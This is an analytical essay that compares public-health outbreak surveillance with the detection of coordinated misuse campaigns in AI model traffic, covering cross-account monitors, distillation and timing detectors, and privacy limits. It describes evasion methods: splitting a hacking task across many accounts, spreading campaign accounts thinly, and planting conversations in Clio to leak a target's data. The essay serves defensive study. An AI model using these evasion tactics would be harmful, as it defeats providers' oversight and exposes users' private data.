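The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started BioWatch in 2003, after letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people in 2001, killing five. BioWatch is meant to detect a cloud of dangerous microbes before people fall ill. According to *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, about 600 collectors in more than 30 cities draw air through filters. Staff take the filters to laboratories to test for the genetic signatures of five kinds of microbe. A result takes 12 to 36 hours, and the system cost nearly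 $87 million in the 2015 fiscal year.

From 2003 to 2014, the laboratories declared 149 alarms, none of which was linked to an attack or a threat to public health. Assuming all 600 collectors supplied one sample a day throughout, only about one sample in 18,000 caused a false alarm, but attacks are so rare that every alarm was still false. Given this record, real attacks are unlikely to account for more than 2% of such alarms, so a local official deciding whether to close a railway station would have good reason to wait for more evidence.

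Most of the alarms came from a harmless relative of the bacterium that causes tularaemia, a serious infection. The relative has similar genes and lives naturally in the environment. Scientists had no reason to find out how common it was before BioWatch, which the government deployed within 80 days of announcing it. Between 2011 and 2012, DHS adopted a stricter threshold and more specific tests, and GAO counted no further alarms through 2014. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned that the problem could return because microbes keep evolving.

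The absence of alarms after 2012 could mean that the new tests correctly exclude harmless relatives of the target pathogens, or that the stricter threshold made the system less sensitive. DHS officials told GAO that BioWatch could detect an attack big enough to cause 10,000 casualties. But the department had not set the performance requirements needed to check this, such as the lowest concentration each detector must detect. It could not release real anthrax in a city, so it tested the equipment in chambers and with harmless substitutes.

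Six years later, DHS still had not carried out GAO's recommendation to set such requirements, according to GAO's *DHS Exploring New Methods to Replace BioWatch* (2021). It had cancelled two attempts to improve or replace the system and begun a third, which combined air sensors with an algorithm for spotting anomalies. The algorithm was supposed to reduce false alarms set off by pollen, soil and diesel exhaust, but nobody had used one for this purpose in a civilian city. DHS later paused the programme until it had assessed its capabilities, as Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reports.

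BioWatch outlasted the office that ran it. Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026) reports that DHS has dispersed the office's staff and functions, but DHS's *Homeland Security BioWatch Program* (2026) offered about $10 million in new grants this spring. DHS is still looking for a way to detect microbes that are not in its reference libraries. In November 2026, it named eight finalists in a competition for algorithms that could do this, according to Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026).

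### Harmless relatives in model traffic

The equivalent in model traffic is benign coordination, such as a company's translation script that looks like a propaganda network. A provider that has never searched for coordinated groups doesn't know how many innocent ones its traffic contains. Unlike BioWatch's designers, it can find out before relying on the alarms by running the detector on several months of stored traffic and having staff review the groups it flags. It would need to repeat the test as new tools become popular.

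A provider can also test its detector more realistically, because it can add a simulated campaign to a copy of its traffic without harming anyone. It can then set a performance standard in advance, such as detecting within seven days 80% of rental frauds that use forty accounts, with no more than two false alarms a week. But like the harmless substitutes in BioWatch's tests, a simulated campaign may be easier to detect than a real one.

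Without such a standard, a safety team tired of false alarms can keep raising the threshold until the alarms stop. Managers might see this as an improvement, even though the detector may no longer be able to find anything.

### COVID-19 and the definition of a case

After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system through which hospitals report infectious diseases. It later added aberration detection software, but this counted only diseases on its list, so it could not register COVID-19 in December 2019. China had anticipated this problem and also let hospitals report "pneumonia of unknown cause", a category intended for something like a new SARS. That category worked only if a doctor recognised a case as unusual and the hospital reported it.

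Official Chinese accounts credit the first report to Zhang Jixian, a doctor in Wuhan who saw an elderly couple with pneumonia in late December. Their son felt well, but a scan showed the same abnormalities in his lungs. Zhang reported the cases on 27 December. Three days later another doctor, Li Wenliang, warned former classmates in a private chat group. The police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. Accounts still differ on how much local officials knew by then and how far they delayed reports to the national authorities.

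The CDC at first restricted COVID-19 testing mainly to people with symptoms who had recently been to China or had been in contact with a known patient. These criteria made sense while tests were scarce and every case came from abroad. But testing under them could not detect local spread, because a patient infected by someone undiagnosed met neither condition. On 26 February 2020, the CDC confirmed a case in a Californian who had no such link. The hospital said it had requested a test when the patient was admitted and the criteria had delayed testing. The CDC said it had first heard of the patient on 23 February. It widened the criteria the day after confirming the case.

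A provider that starts every investigation from an already flagged account has a similar blind spot. It can't find campaigns unconnected to flagged accounts, so its records will look as if no such campaigns exist.

Checking some cases outside the definition can correct this. In late February 2020, researchers in Seattle tested some nasal swabs from a flu study for the new virus and found an infected teenager with no known travel. A provider could likewise reserve part of its reviewers' time for groups that look unusual but have no link to known misuse. It can also automatically count the conversations that fit no category, whereas the Chinese category for unexplained pneumonia required a doctor to file a report.

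### An alert that Canada did not send

Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network has searched the news for signs of outbreaks since the 1990s. Its analysts sent alerts to health officials in Canada and abroad, and the network became known for spotting early reports of SARS. Canadian journalists claimed in 2020 that the network had almost stopped issuing alerts in 2019, after managers began requiring higher-level approval.

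An independent panel appointed by the government found in its final report, published in 2021, that the network's analysts had noticed reports of the Wuhan pneumonia at the end of December 2019 and included them in a daily report to Canadian officials. They did not issue a formal alert. An alert might have changed little, because the news reports were already public. But when a network needs senior approval to pass on a warning, the delay uses up some of the time gained by detecting an outbreak early.

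A provider could have the same problem if one team runs the detector, another can suspend accounts, and a third manages the relationship with a large customer. Suppose the detector takes two days to find a campaign and approval takes ten. Halving the detection time would cut the total from twelve days to eleven, while halving the approval time would cut it to seven.

Approval also protects innocent customers, so removing it would be a mistake. A provider could require approval only for bans and let analysts immediately limit an account's volume for a day or two. Even this is difficult if the detector raises many false alarms, because each one would inconvenience innocent customers.

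### The people who noticed

In August 1999, Deborah Asnis, a doctor at a hospital in Queens, called New York City's health department about patients with brain inflammation and unusual muscle weakness. The CDC initially identified the disease as St. Louis encephalitis. Meanwhile, Tracey McNamara, a veterinary pathologist at the Bronx Zoo, was examining dead crows and zoo birds. She suspected that the human and bird outbreaks were linked, but St. Louis encephalitis does not normally kill birds. Laboratories did not establish until late September that the cause was West Nile virus, which had never before been found in the Americas.

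No surveillance system at the time combined the human and bird cases. A provider's evidence can be just as divided, with odd requests in one team's logs, stolen payment cards in another's, and victims' complaints in a support inbox. Combining these sources may be more useful than improving the test on any one of them.

The anthrax attacks of 2001 show that a person can notice an outbreak from very few cases. A doctor in Florida suspected anthrax after seeing bacteria in the spinal fluid of a single patient, Robert Stevens, who died on 5 October (Mauroni, 2026, *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax*). The attacks made only 22 people ill across several states, far too few to stand out in counts of emergency-room visits. Mauroni, who worked at the Pentagon at the time, recalls that the Army sent vehicles to monitor the air around the building, and doubts that they would have prevented any exposure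 in another attack.

Alert doctors are not a reliable system either. Some people in New York developed anthrax sores in late September, but doctors recognised the cause only after the Florida case made the news. *A Bayesian System to Detect and Track Outbreaks of Influenza-Like Illnesses* points out that a doctor who sees only one or two cases may not think them worth mentioning. People also tend to remember the doctors who noticed something, because nobody records when other doctors fail to report a case.

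According to an opinion piece in The Hill, the committee overseeing the BioWatch programme in Seattle was the first to detect COVID-19 in the US, because it was the only place where the city's health and safety officials met regularly. This is hard to reconcile with the first confirmed US case, a patient who had returned from Wuhan, read a public warning about the virus and gone to a clinic north of Seattle. Still, the committee's contacts may well have helped officials respond, even though BioWatch's air samplers could not detect the virus.

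AI providers have fewer people who can notice and report unusual cases than health departments do. Nurses and doctors see hospital patients, but usually no employee reads a conversation with a model. Automated review can check far more conversations than people could, but a reviewing model that can only choose from a list of harms cannot flag an oddity that isn't on the list. Adding a free-text field for anything unusual would restore some of what an alert doctor provides, as long as somebody reads the answers.

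Outsiders can report misuse too, as they did with two of the influence operations Anthropic described. Banks, housing websites and police officers may see several victims of the same rental fraud before the provider notices it. The provider could tell them what to look for, give them a named contact and pass their reports to the analysts who run the detector. A report from one defrauded tenant, with the text of the letter attached, would let those analysts search for the other accounts directly.

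## Have these methods caught campaigns in model traffic?

In 2026, researchers planted simulated campaigns in recorded model traffic and tested whether detectors that compare accounts could find them. The best detectors caught most of the simple campaigns, but mainly when the campaign made up a large share of the traffic. None of these tests shows a detector reliably finding a few dozen accounts among the hundreds of thousands that a large provider serves.

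### Adding up weak suspicion

Brown and colleagues simulated hacking campaigns by giving one language model a task from a hacking contest. The model passed pieces of the task to copies of a stronger model, using a separate account for each piece, so that no account showed more than one. A monitor that examined one request at a time caught these campaigns about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of automated attack.

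Their own monitor, which adds up suspicion scores across similar requests from different accounts, has to form clusters as the traffic arrives. It turns each conversation into an embedding and compares it with the centre of every existing cluster. If the nearest centre is similar enough, the conversation joins that cluster and moves its centre slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates. When their combined score passes the limit, or the new request has a high score on its own, a language model reviews these conversations and allows or refuses the new request.

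The researchers hid 50 attacks among harmless conversations, mostly records of AI agents writing code or using websites, and repeated the test five times with new harmless conversations. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
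| 10 | Single-request | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single-request | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single-request | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Comparing accounts raised the detection rate from 55% to 65.8% at the same false-alarm rate, with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The difference is about five attacks out of 50, and repeats of the experiment changed only the harmless conversations, so other attacks could give a noticeably different result. The advantage is clearer at a detection rate of 85%, where comparing accounts cut the false-alarm rate by more than half. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, and a big provider would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

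A false-alarm rate of 1.47% per conversation means 14,700 wrong refusals in a million harmless conversations. If a service with that much traffic also had five campaigns of 50 conversations each, the monitor would catch about three of the campaigns. Even if it refused all 250 harmful conversations, fewer than 2% of its refusals would be correct. The system acts on alarms automatically, so no analyst has to investigate them, but it would interrupt the work of thousands of innocent users. The rate partly reflects a deliberately strict policy, which banned hacking-contest exercises and came with a warning that it could block legitimate security work.

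The monitor also depends on individual requests looking at least slightly suspicious. The single-request monitor caught 55% of the campaigns, so most of them contained a request that looked bad by itself. The forty rental fraudsters' letters would each score close to zero, so their combined score would also be close to zero.

A refusal helps only if it comes before the attack is finished, so the system compares each request only with cluster centres. Comparing it with every earlier request would take too long. About 99% of requests took little longer than under the single-request monitor, and the rest were delayed while a language model read the related conversations. In the slowest cases (the 99th percentile), attackers completed about 25 harmful steps before a refusal, compared with 37 under the single-request monitor.

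Six people then attacked the monitor for two months, with full access to its scores and clusters. To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. People who develop a jailbreak try many variants, often from several accounts. As related attempts built up across sessions, the monitor flagged them more often. A longer history within one conversation helped detection only at first.

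### Comparing what accounts ask about

Khilar's monitor looks for a group of accounts whose requests shift together towards unusual subjects, even if no single request looks suspicious. Khilar developed it on WildChat conversations from April 2023 to April 2024, treating each network address as an account. Repeated tuning on the same weeks makes a detector look better than it is, so Khilar then fixed every setting and ran the monitor once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. Khilar also wrote down predictions before each experiment in the project, and 74 of the 184 predictions were wrong.

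For each test, Khilar took a sample of 101 to 252 accounts from one week and replaced 50 of them with campaign accounts. These 50 accounts sent about 1,640 maths problems from a public dataset, or about 33 each, as a company might do to distil a model's mathematical skill. Khilar counted a detection only if the monitor raised an alarm with the campaign present and raised none on the same sample without it.

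The monitor summarises each account's requests for the week as a fingerprint of their subjects, based on embeddings. It compares that fingerprint with all traffic from the previous four weeks, so that an account does not stand out merely for asking about something popular. Then it searches for a group of accounts that differ from normal traffic in the same direction, and scores the group:

score = ln(broad concentration) − ln(narrow concentration)

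Concentration measures how closely the group's requests resemble each other, with a value of 1 for independent requests from normal traffic. The broad version rises when requests share a subject, and the narrow version rises when their texts are nearly identical. The score is the natural log of broad concentration divided by narrow. Suppose fifty accounts send different maths problems, with a broad concentration of 60 and a narrow one of 2. Their score is ln 30, or 3.4. A company script that sends almost the same text every time might have values of 60 and 20, for a score of 1.1. The monitor raises an alarm when a score is higher than those of 99% of comparable samples from past weeks.

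Khilar tried three ways of choosing the group. One gives more weight to accounts that differ strongly from normal traffic, another uses only the direction of the difference, and a third scores up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score. For comparison, Khilar also ran a simple scan of topic volumes, which counts the requests in each topic and compares them with counts from the previous eight weeks.

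| Detector | False alarms per weekly sample | Maths campaigns caught | Alarms from harmless benchmarking, 10 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chosen by size of difference | 1.8% | 86% | 87% |
| Group chosen by direction only | 1.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Best of up to 20 groups | 1.9% | 97% | 97% |
| Topic volumes | 1.5% | 61% | 46% |

On 24 of the earlier weeks, tests that judged accounts one by one caught at most 1% of such campaigns.

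These false-alarm rates are per test, while those of Brown and colleagues are per conversation. If a provider ran one test a week, a rate of 2% would mean about one false alarm a year. On a service with a million conversations a week, the monitor that adds up suspicion scores would wrongly refuse 14,700 of them every week. But 17 weeks are too few to measure a 2% rate precisely, since only two or three of them had any false alarms.

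### The topic-volume scan

The scan of topic volumes is the closest test so far of the methods that health departments use. It compares each count with recent history, as C1 does, and searches many groups for the largest excess, as a scan statistic does. Its detection rate of 61% is less impressive given that the campaign made up at least a fifth of the accounts in every sample. A health department would expect to notice a disease that affected a fifth of the city. Even a campaign this large did not always stand out, probably because ordinary topic counts in these small samples varied so much from week to week, partly due to a few heavy users.

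The scan's false-alarm rate was also unstable. When Khilar repeated the test with a different embedding model, the rate rose from 1.5% to 6.2% and the detection rate fell to 48%. With all of a week's active accounts instead of a sample, the scan caught 84% of campaigns, but its false-alarm rate was 11.3%. Most safety teams could tolerate a false alarm every nine weeks, but they would find it harder to rely on a limit set for one every hundred weeks that produced eleven times as many. Setting the limit from the whole history instead of eight weeks brought false alarms under control, but the scan then caught only 3% of the campaigns.

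The more elaborate detectors had similar trouble during development. Khilar first set fixed limits using early weeks, and these gave false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the intended 1%, because people's use of the chatbot kept changing. Recalculating the limits from recent whole weeks helped, but a provider can still expect about twice as many false alarms as planned.

### A shift in subject is not evidence of misuse

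The monitor responds to any group that concentrates on a subject most users rarely raise, although Khilar designed its score to recognise machine-written training questions, which cover one subject with few repeats. In the earlier weeks, the monitor's original version caught 94% of campaigns that used maths questions written by people and 79% of those that used generated ones.

This makes some campaigns much easier to find than others. In another run on the earlier weeks, the same version caught 93% of campaigns about maths and 62% of those about programming, but only 1% of those that used a broad mixture of instructions. It also caught 12% of campaigns built from real users' requests on one narrow subject, which is the result most relevant to the rental fraudsters.

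It also explains the alarms about customers who benchmark a model with a standard set of maths questions. Three accounts were enough to set off the original version in 88% of tests. An exam covering many subjects rarely caused an alarm. A provider could keep a list of customers who benchmark its models, but it would have to identify them, and a distiller could claim to be one.

When the original version did raise an alarm on the earlier weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts it named belonged to the campaign, but it named only 12% to 31% of the campaign's 50 accounts, or roughly 6 to 15. Those accounts give an investigator a good place to start. With 30% of a campaign's accounts already known, Khilar recovered 96% to 100% of all its accounts by adding those whose requests moved most closely with the known ones. This experiment assumed that the investigator knew how many accounts to look for,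 which would rarely be true.

### The limit set by benign coordination

Benign coordination puts a limit on detection that no algorithm can avoid. If ordinary users sometimes behave exactly as a campaign would, a test that raises an alarm for the campaign must also raise one for them. Khilar turns this into a simple bound:

detection rate ≤ α / π

Here α is the false-alarm rate per week, and π is the share of campaign-free weeks in which a harmless group behaves just like the campaign. Suppose α is 1% and π is 10%. In 1,000 campaign-free weeks, the provider accepts 10 false alarms, and a matching harmless group appears in 100 of the weeks. Even if all 10 alarms fall in those 100 weeks, the test flags only 10% of those weeks. The test can't distinguish them from weeks with the campaign, so it can detect the campaign at most 10% of the time.

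If a matching harmless group appears every week, the bound equals the false-alarm rate, and the test is no better than raising alarms at random. By the same formula, a provider that wants to catch 70% of campaigns when π is 10% must accept a false-alarm rate of at least 7%, or about one false alarm every 14 weeks. That rate may be acceptable for a single test, but not for a thousand tests run side by side.

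The bound assumes that the harmless group's requests follow the same statistical pattern as the campaign's and are independent of everything else that week. It applies only to the data the test examines. Students with the same homework may send the same questions as a distiller, but they probably pay with different cards and connect from a university network. Adding payment and network data can therefore separate the two groups when better analysis of the same text cannot.

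Nobody outside the companies knows how large π is at a real provider, and it can change. Khilar measured how strongly accounts moved together in WildChat, compared with the same requests shuffled among accounts. During the development period, the strongest shared pattern was 1.14 times as large as in the shuffled data, and in the 17 later weeks it was 2.22 times as large.

If a campaign differs even slightly from harmless groups, a provider can wait for the evidence to build up. A standard result in statistics gives the average number of weeks that the best possible test needs:

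weeks ≈ ln(1 / α) / D

D measures how different the weekly scores are with and without the campaign, and α is now the chance that the series of tests ever raises a false alarm. With α at 1%, the numerator is 4.6, so a campaign with a D of 2 takes a little over two weeks to detect, and one with a D of 0.2 takes 23 weeks. When Khilar held α at 1%, the original version of the monitor typically needed three weeks to flag the maths campaign. Separate weekly tests usually flagged it in the first week, but they also raised at least one false alarm within 16 weeks in a quarter of the runs without a campaign.

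A provider could also test a suspicious group by slowing its accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether the work moves to other accounts. In Khilar's simulations, this identified every campaign that moved its work to accounts outside the flagged group. But a legitimate team that shared its work among several accounts set off the test in 82% to 98% of runs, and the experiment took twelve weeks. An active test, like a passive one, can only show that accounts are working together.

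### When campaign accounts are rare

The 50 campaign accounts made up between a fifth and a half of each sample in the main test, but they would be 0.05% of 100,000 accounts. Khilar tested the effect of this share by keeping the campaign the same and adding more and more ordinary accounts.

| Accounts | Campaign's share | Caught, choosing the group by size of difference | Caught, using the best of up to 20 groups |
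|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

Khilar set the alarm limits for these results with hindsight, so that exactly 1% of the harmless test samples would exceed them. A provider has to set its limits beforehand. When Khilar set them that way, the version that considers up to 20 groups had a false-alarm rate of about 5% in populations of 5,000 to 7,552 accounts and caught between 53% and 100% of the simple campaigns in them. Khilar concludes that no detector was accurate and well calibrated enough to use when campaign accounts made up 2.5% of the population or less.

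That conclusion depends partly on the strict 1% target, since many safety teams would accept a false alarm every 20 weeks. But the large populations are unrealistically easy to monitor. WildChat has only a few hundred active accounts a week, so Khilar built the larger populations by combining accounts from different weeks of the year. This breaks up groups of people who reacted to the same news or deadline. Such groups can trigger false alarms, so the false-alarm rate on a real service would probably be higher.

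The simpler version failed because its search picked out other groups, which had more in common than the campaign did. When Khilar scored the 50 campaign accounts directly, their score was above the alarm limit at every population size. A provider can improve its chances by searching a smaller population, as long as the campaign stays together in it. For example, if the 50 accounts all opened in a month when only 1,000 accounts did, they are 5% of that month's accounts instead of 0.05% of the whole population. Dividing accounts at random would make detection harder. When Khilar split a population into small samples with one campaign account in each, every detector failed in all 352 tests.

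The campaign's share has a similar effect on a detector that doesn't look for groups at all. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* compares the latest 1,500 requests, from any number of accounts, with harmless requests from the past. It uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

discrepancy = average similarity within the new requests + average similarity within the old ones − 2 × average similarity between new and old

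If both sets cover the same subjects in the same proportions, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. With a false-alarm rate of 0.3% per set of 1,500 requests, the detector caught every test campaign that supplied at least 25% of the requests, 93.7% of those that supplied 10%, and 59% of those that supplied 5%. In a separate comparison of set sizes, it caught 74.4% of campaigns with a 5% share in sets of 1,500 requests, but only 1.2% in sets of 100.

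Most of the harmless requests in that test came from fixed collections of text, such as film reviews and news articles, so what counted as normal never changed. When Khilar ran the same kind of detector on real weeks of WildChat traffic, its false-alarm rate was 11.6% instead of the intended 1%. The detector also needs past data free of campaigns. When 5% of the requests in its reference set came from a campaign, it gave false alarms on 62.7% of harmless sets, because traffic without the campaign looked unusual.

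### Timing instead of text

*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* describes a detector that uses only the times at which requests arrive and answers finish, not what accounts ask. It relies on campaigns usually being run by a program that hands out work. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts. Each copy waits for one answer before sending its next request, so no more than eight accounts are busy at once. The number of busy accounts therefore stays steadier than it would with 40 independent people, who would sometimes all be idle and sometimes send many requests at once.

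This is the only one of the four tests that used a provider's own records of when each request started and ended. The data cover three separate hours on Chutes, a public platform that runs AI models, with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts in each. In one of those hours, a search of all accounts, without any initial suspects, found a group of 46 that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests. If customers had spread that many requests among the accounts at random, the totals would have ranged from roughly 160 to 215, so a program was almost certainly assigning the requests in turn. A later search of only the busier accounts found a similar group of 56 in another hour.

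It is unknown whether these groups were misusing anything. Sharing accounts in this way may be legitimate on an open platform, and the detector cannot distinguish a campaign from a company that spreads its work over several accounts. If there are ten such companies for every campaign, about 9% of the groups it finds will be campaigns. The same search missed the campaign that the study had planted in each of the three hours, because the planted accounts were less busy than the real groups.

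The detector did better when it started from accounts already under suspicion. Given a fifth of a planted group, it ranked all other accounts by how well their timing fitted the group's. After 20 minutes of data, for four kinds of work-sharing program, a randomly chosen member of the group ranked above a randomly chosen outsider 94% to 100% of the time. At 95%, with 3,000 outsiders, an average of about 150 outsiders would still rank above each member, so an investigator would need other evidence before banning anyone.

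### Planted campaigns and public logs

The planted campaigns cover only a narrow range of what real operators do. Brown and colleagues used one program to generate all their attacks, and took the tasks from hacking contests, where each task has a definite solution and usually ends once somebody finds it. Khilar did not simulate a relay like Moonshot's, in which accounts pass on the requests of real customers. If those requests follow the same pattern as everyone else's, the bound on detection applies in full. In the 17 later weeks, none of the four detectors in the table above caught any campaign made of randomly chosen real requests.

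In the tests that simulated operators who understood the detector, the operators could lower its detection rate, sometimes to zero, but often with some loss of speed or usefulness.

Public logs are also an imperfect substitute for a provider's traffic. WildChat contains conversations with a chatbot, whereas much distillation happens through the API. Counting network addresses instead of accounts merges some users and splits others. Khilar's main test also excluded accounts with fewer than ten requests in a week, which might include those of a patient operator.

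A public log may contain real campaigns that nobody has labelled, so some apparent false alarms may be correct. Something similar happened in the timing study. In one of the hours, random groups of busy accounts set off more alarms than expected, and all the excess alarms came from groups that included several of the 46 accounts that shared a program.

All four studies simulated either hacking or distillation. None planted a fraud or propaganda campaign, and none tested whether a detector could find a kind of harm its designers had not anticipated. Distillation is also unusually easy to detect, because it requires many requests on the same subject. The forty rental fraudsters send fewer than 500 requests a week, about a third as many as the simulated maths campaign, and many honest people write about the same subject as the fraudsters.

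Providers have reported successes against real distillers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. That figure measures the reduction in data collected rather than the share of campaigns detected, so it cannot be compared with the detection rates in these tests. The timing study quotes a provider's report that classifiers ban distillation accounts, often within two hours of a campaign's start, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If classifiers work that quickly, a detector that needs a week of traffic would mainly be useful for the campaigns they miss.

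## What does privacy protection cost in detection, and can providers pool what they see?

The detectors researchers tested in 2026 had unrestricted access to the records they searched. Providers limit what their own analysts can see, and the limits that protect users best also hide small campaigns. Anthropic therefore switches off two of its privacy protections when it looks for misuse. A provider that protected every account by adding noise to its counts could still notice a campaign of several hundred accounts, but would often miss a campaign of forty. Pooling counts with other providers could recover some of the lost signal, but AI companies mostly share information about campaigns they have already found.

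### Clio's privacy layers and the safety exception

Tamkin and colleagues describe four layers of protection in Clio, Anthropic's topic-clustering tool:

1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
2. Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations.
3. The model that writes each cluster's title and description has instructions to leave out private information too.
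4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

They tested these layers on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained details that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. The share fell to about 1.5% for the summaries and to zero for the cluster descriptions. A language model made these judgments, and it was right on 98% of 1,237 separate test examples.

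These results apply to Clio's research runs. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the second and fourth layers and can link the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see these results, and some of them can also read the conversations in a suspicious cluster. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations, which can only be true of the research runs.

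Anthropic has a good reason for the exception, since it can't ban an anonymous cluster. But in safety work, users' privacy depends on internal rules about who may look at their data and why, and outsiders can't check whether staff follow those rules.

Studies done for research sometimes reveal misuse as well. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups studied Claude conversations through Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. When such a study turns up violations, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its safety team.

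### What a minimum group size hides

An aggregation threshold is the minimum number of accounts a group must contain before analysts may see it. Suppose the threshold is 50 accounts, and a campaign starts with five accounts and doubles every week. It has 40 accounts in the fourth week and 80 in the fifth, so analysts can't see it until the fifth week. With a threshold of 200, they couldn't see it until the seventh.

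A threshold of 50 would hide the forty rental fraudsters, because they and the five honest landlords who mention living abroad form a group of 45. Analysts could still see the broader group of a hundred accounts that ask for rental letters, but the campaign's scan score there is only 11.1, compared with 58.9 in the narrow group. Such a threshold would also have removed some of the useful clusters in New York's free-text system, including nine people who drank tainted coffee and five with lead-paint exposure.

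Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. In response, Anthropic plans to require substantially more users per cluster in future research. This should weaken detection only slightly as long as safety runs have no such minimum, though the safety team will get fewer leads from research.

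Thresholds also don't hide everything below them. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The system suppresses the high-frustration category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that it contains one conversation.

### An attack on usage summaries

A minimum group size protects a user only if the other members of the group are real people unconnected to an attacker. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted conversations in a local copy of Clio, designed to join a target's conversation in one cluster and make the summarising model reveal what the target had written. The target conversations were invented medical ones, mixed with real conversations from the public WildChat log.

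When Clio ran on Claude models with about 1,000 conversations, an attacker who knew a target's age, gender and one symptom correctly named the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% when guessing from the same facts without Clio's output. The attack became much weaker as the dataset grew. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, it extracted the disease in only about 2% of cases, but all of those answers were correct. Annamalai and colleagues also found that a model checking the summaries for private information was unreliable and missed major leaks.

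Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because an outsider doesn't know in advance which weeks a study will cover or what questions it will include. Annamalai and colleagues reply that researchers who take part in the study, or their acquaintances, might know.

For ordinary attackers, the numbers support Anthropic's position. Suppose a service handles 50 million conversations during the study period and the study samples 250,000, or one in 200. An attacker would have to send about 9,800 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would still have only a one-in-200 chance of being included. Population-level surveillance is also good at finding patterns like thousands of near-identical messages. But a privacy guarantee that depends on an attack being expensive weakens as automated accounts get cheaper.

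### Differential privacy for a daily count

Differential privacy does not depend on what an attacker knows or can afford. The system adds random noise to its results, so that any result is almost as likely with a given account in the data as without it. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one account, M the system, and S any set of possible results. Then:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

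A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is 1.105, so one account's presence can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely.

For a count in which each account appears at most once, the standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or 14.1 accounts at ε = 0.1. The count also varies naturally. If accounts act independently, a category that averages 100 accounts a day has a standard deviation of 10. Variances add, so the excess needed for an alarm at three standard deviations is:

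3 × √(average + 2/ε²)

For the category with 100 accounts, the excess needed is 3 × √(100 + 200), or about 52 accounts instead of 30. The table shows the excess needed at other levels of privacy.

| Average accounts a day | No noise | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 30 | 52 | 425 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 43 | 424 |

At ε = 0.1, detection requires less than twice as large an excess as it would without noise in the large category, and about fourteen times as large in the small one. Noise therefore removes most of the advantage of watching narrow categories, as in the rental example. The last two columns give the forty fraudsters' excess in standard deviations of the weekly count.

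| Category | Accounts expected in a week | No noise | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business letters | 6,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rental letters | 60 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Rental letters from an owner abroad | 5 | 17.9 | 2.8 |

With noise, the campaign doesn't reach three standard deviations in any category.

These figures are rough because they treat the total variation as a normal curve, and they understate how much the privacy noise hinders detection in small categories. Laplace noise exceeds three of its own standard deviations about 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.135% for a normal curve. To keep false alarms at 0.135% per category per day, the category that averages one account would need an excess of about 59 accounts instead of 43.

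If each account belongs to only one category, the provider can publish counts for thousands of categories at the same ε. If an account can appear in up to five categories, the noise must be five times as large, and the excess needed for detection in the category with 100 accounts rises to about 214.

### Repeated releases and large groups

Every new release reveals a little more about the same accounts, so the values of ε add up. A provider's privacy budget is the largest total it will allow. Thirty daily counts at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of up to 3, and since e³ is about 20, an account's presence could make some sequence of results twenty times as likely. To keep the month's total at 0.1, the provider would have to use ε = 0.0033 each day. The category with 100 accounts would then need an excess of about 1,270.

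More careful accounting makes the total privacy loss grow more slowly. The sparse vector technique, which is also standard, reports only whether a noisy count has passed a noisy limit. The provider counts the privacy loss once for a whole series of days without an alarm, and again after each alarm. With a total ε of 0.1, the excess needed is about 190 accounts, however many days without an alarm come first. Analysts would learn only that the category had risen, which may be enough to start an investigation.

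Differential privacy protects individual accounts but does not hide a large group of them. For a group of forty, the limit is 40 × ε, or 4 in this example, so together they can make a result up to 55 times (e⁴) as likely as it would be without them. A large campaign therefore remains detectable, but a noisy count can also reveal activity in a real community, such as a wave of immigration questions in one language.

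A provider needs to add the noise only to results that leave the protected system. It can run its detector on exact counts, as Anthropic apparently does in safety work, and control who sees the output. It would face the detection losses in these tables if it wanted to show counts to ordinary employees, other companies or the public without exposing any account.

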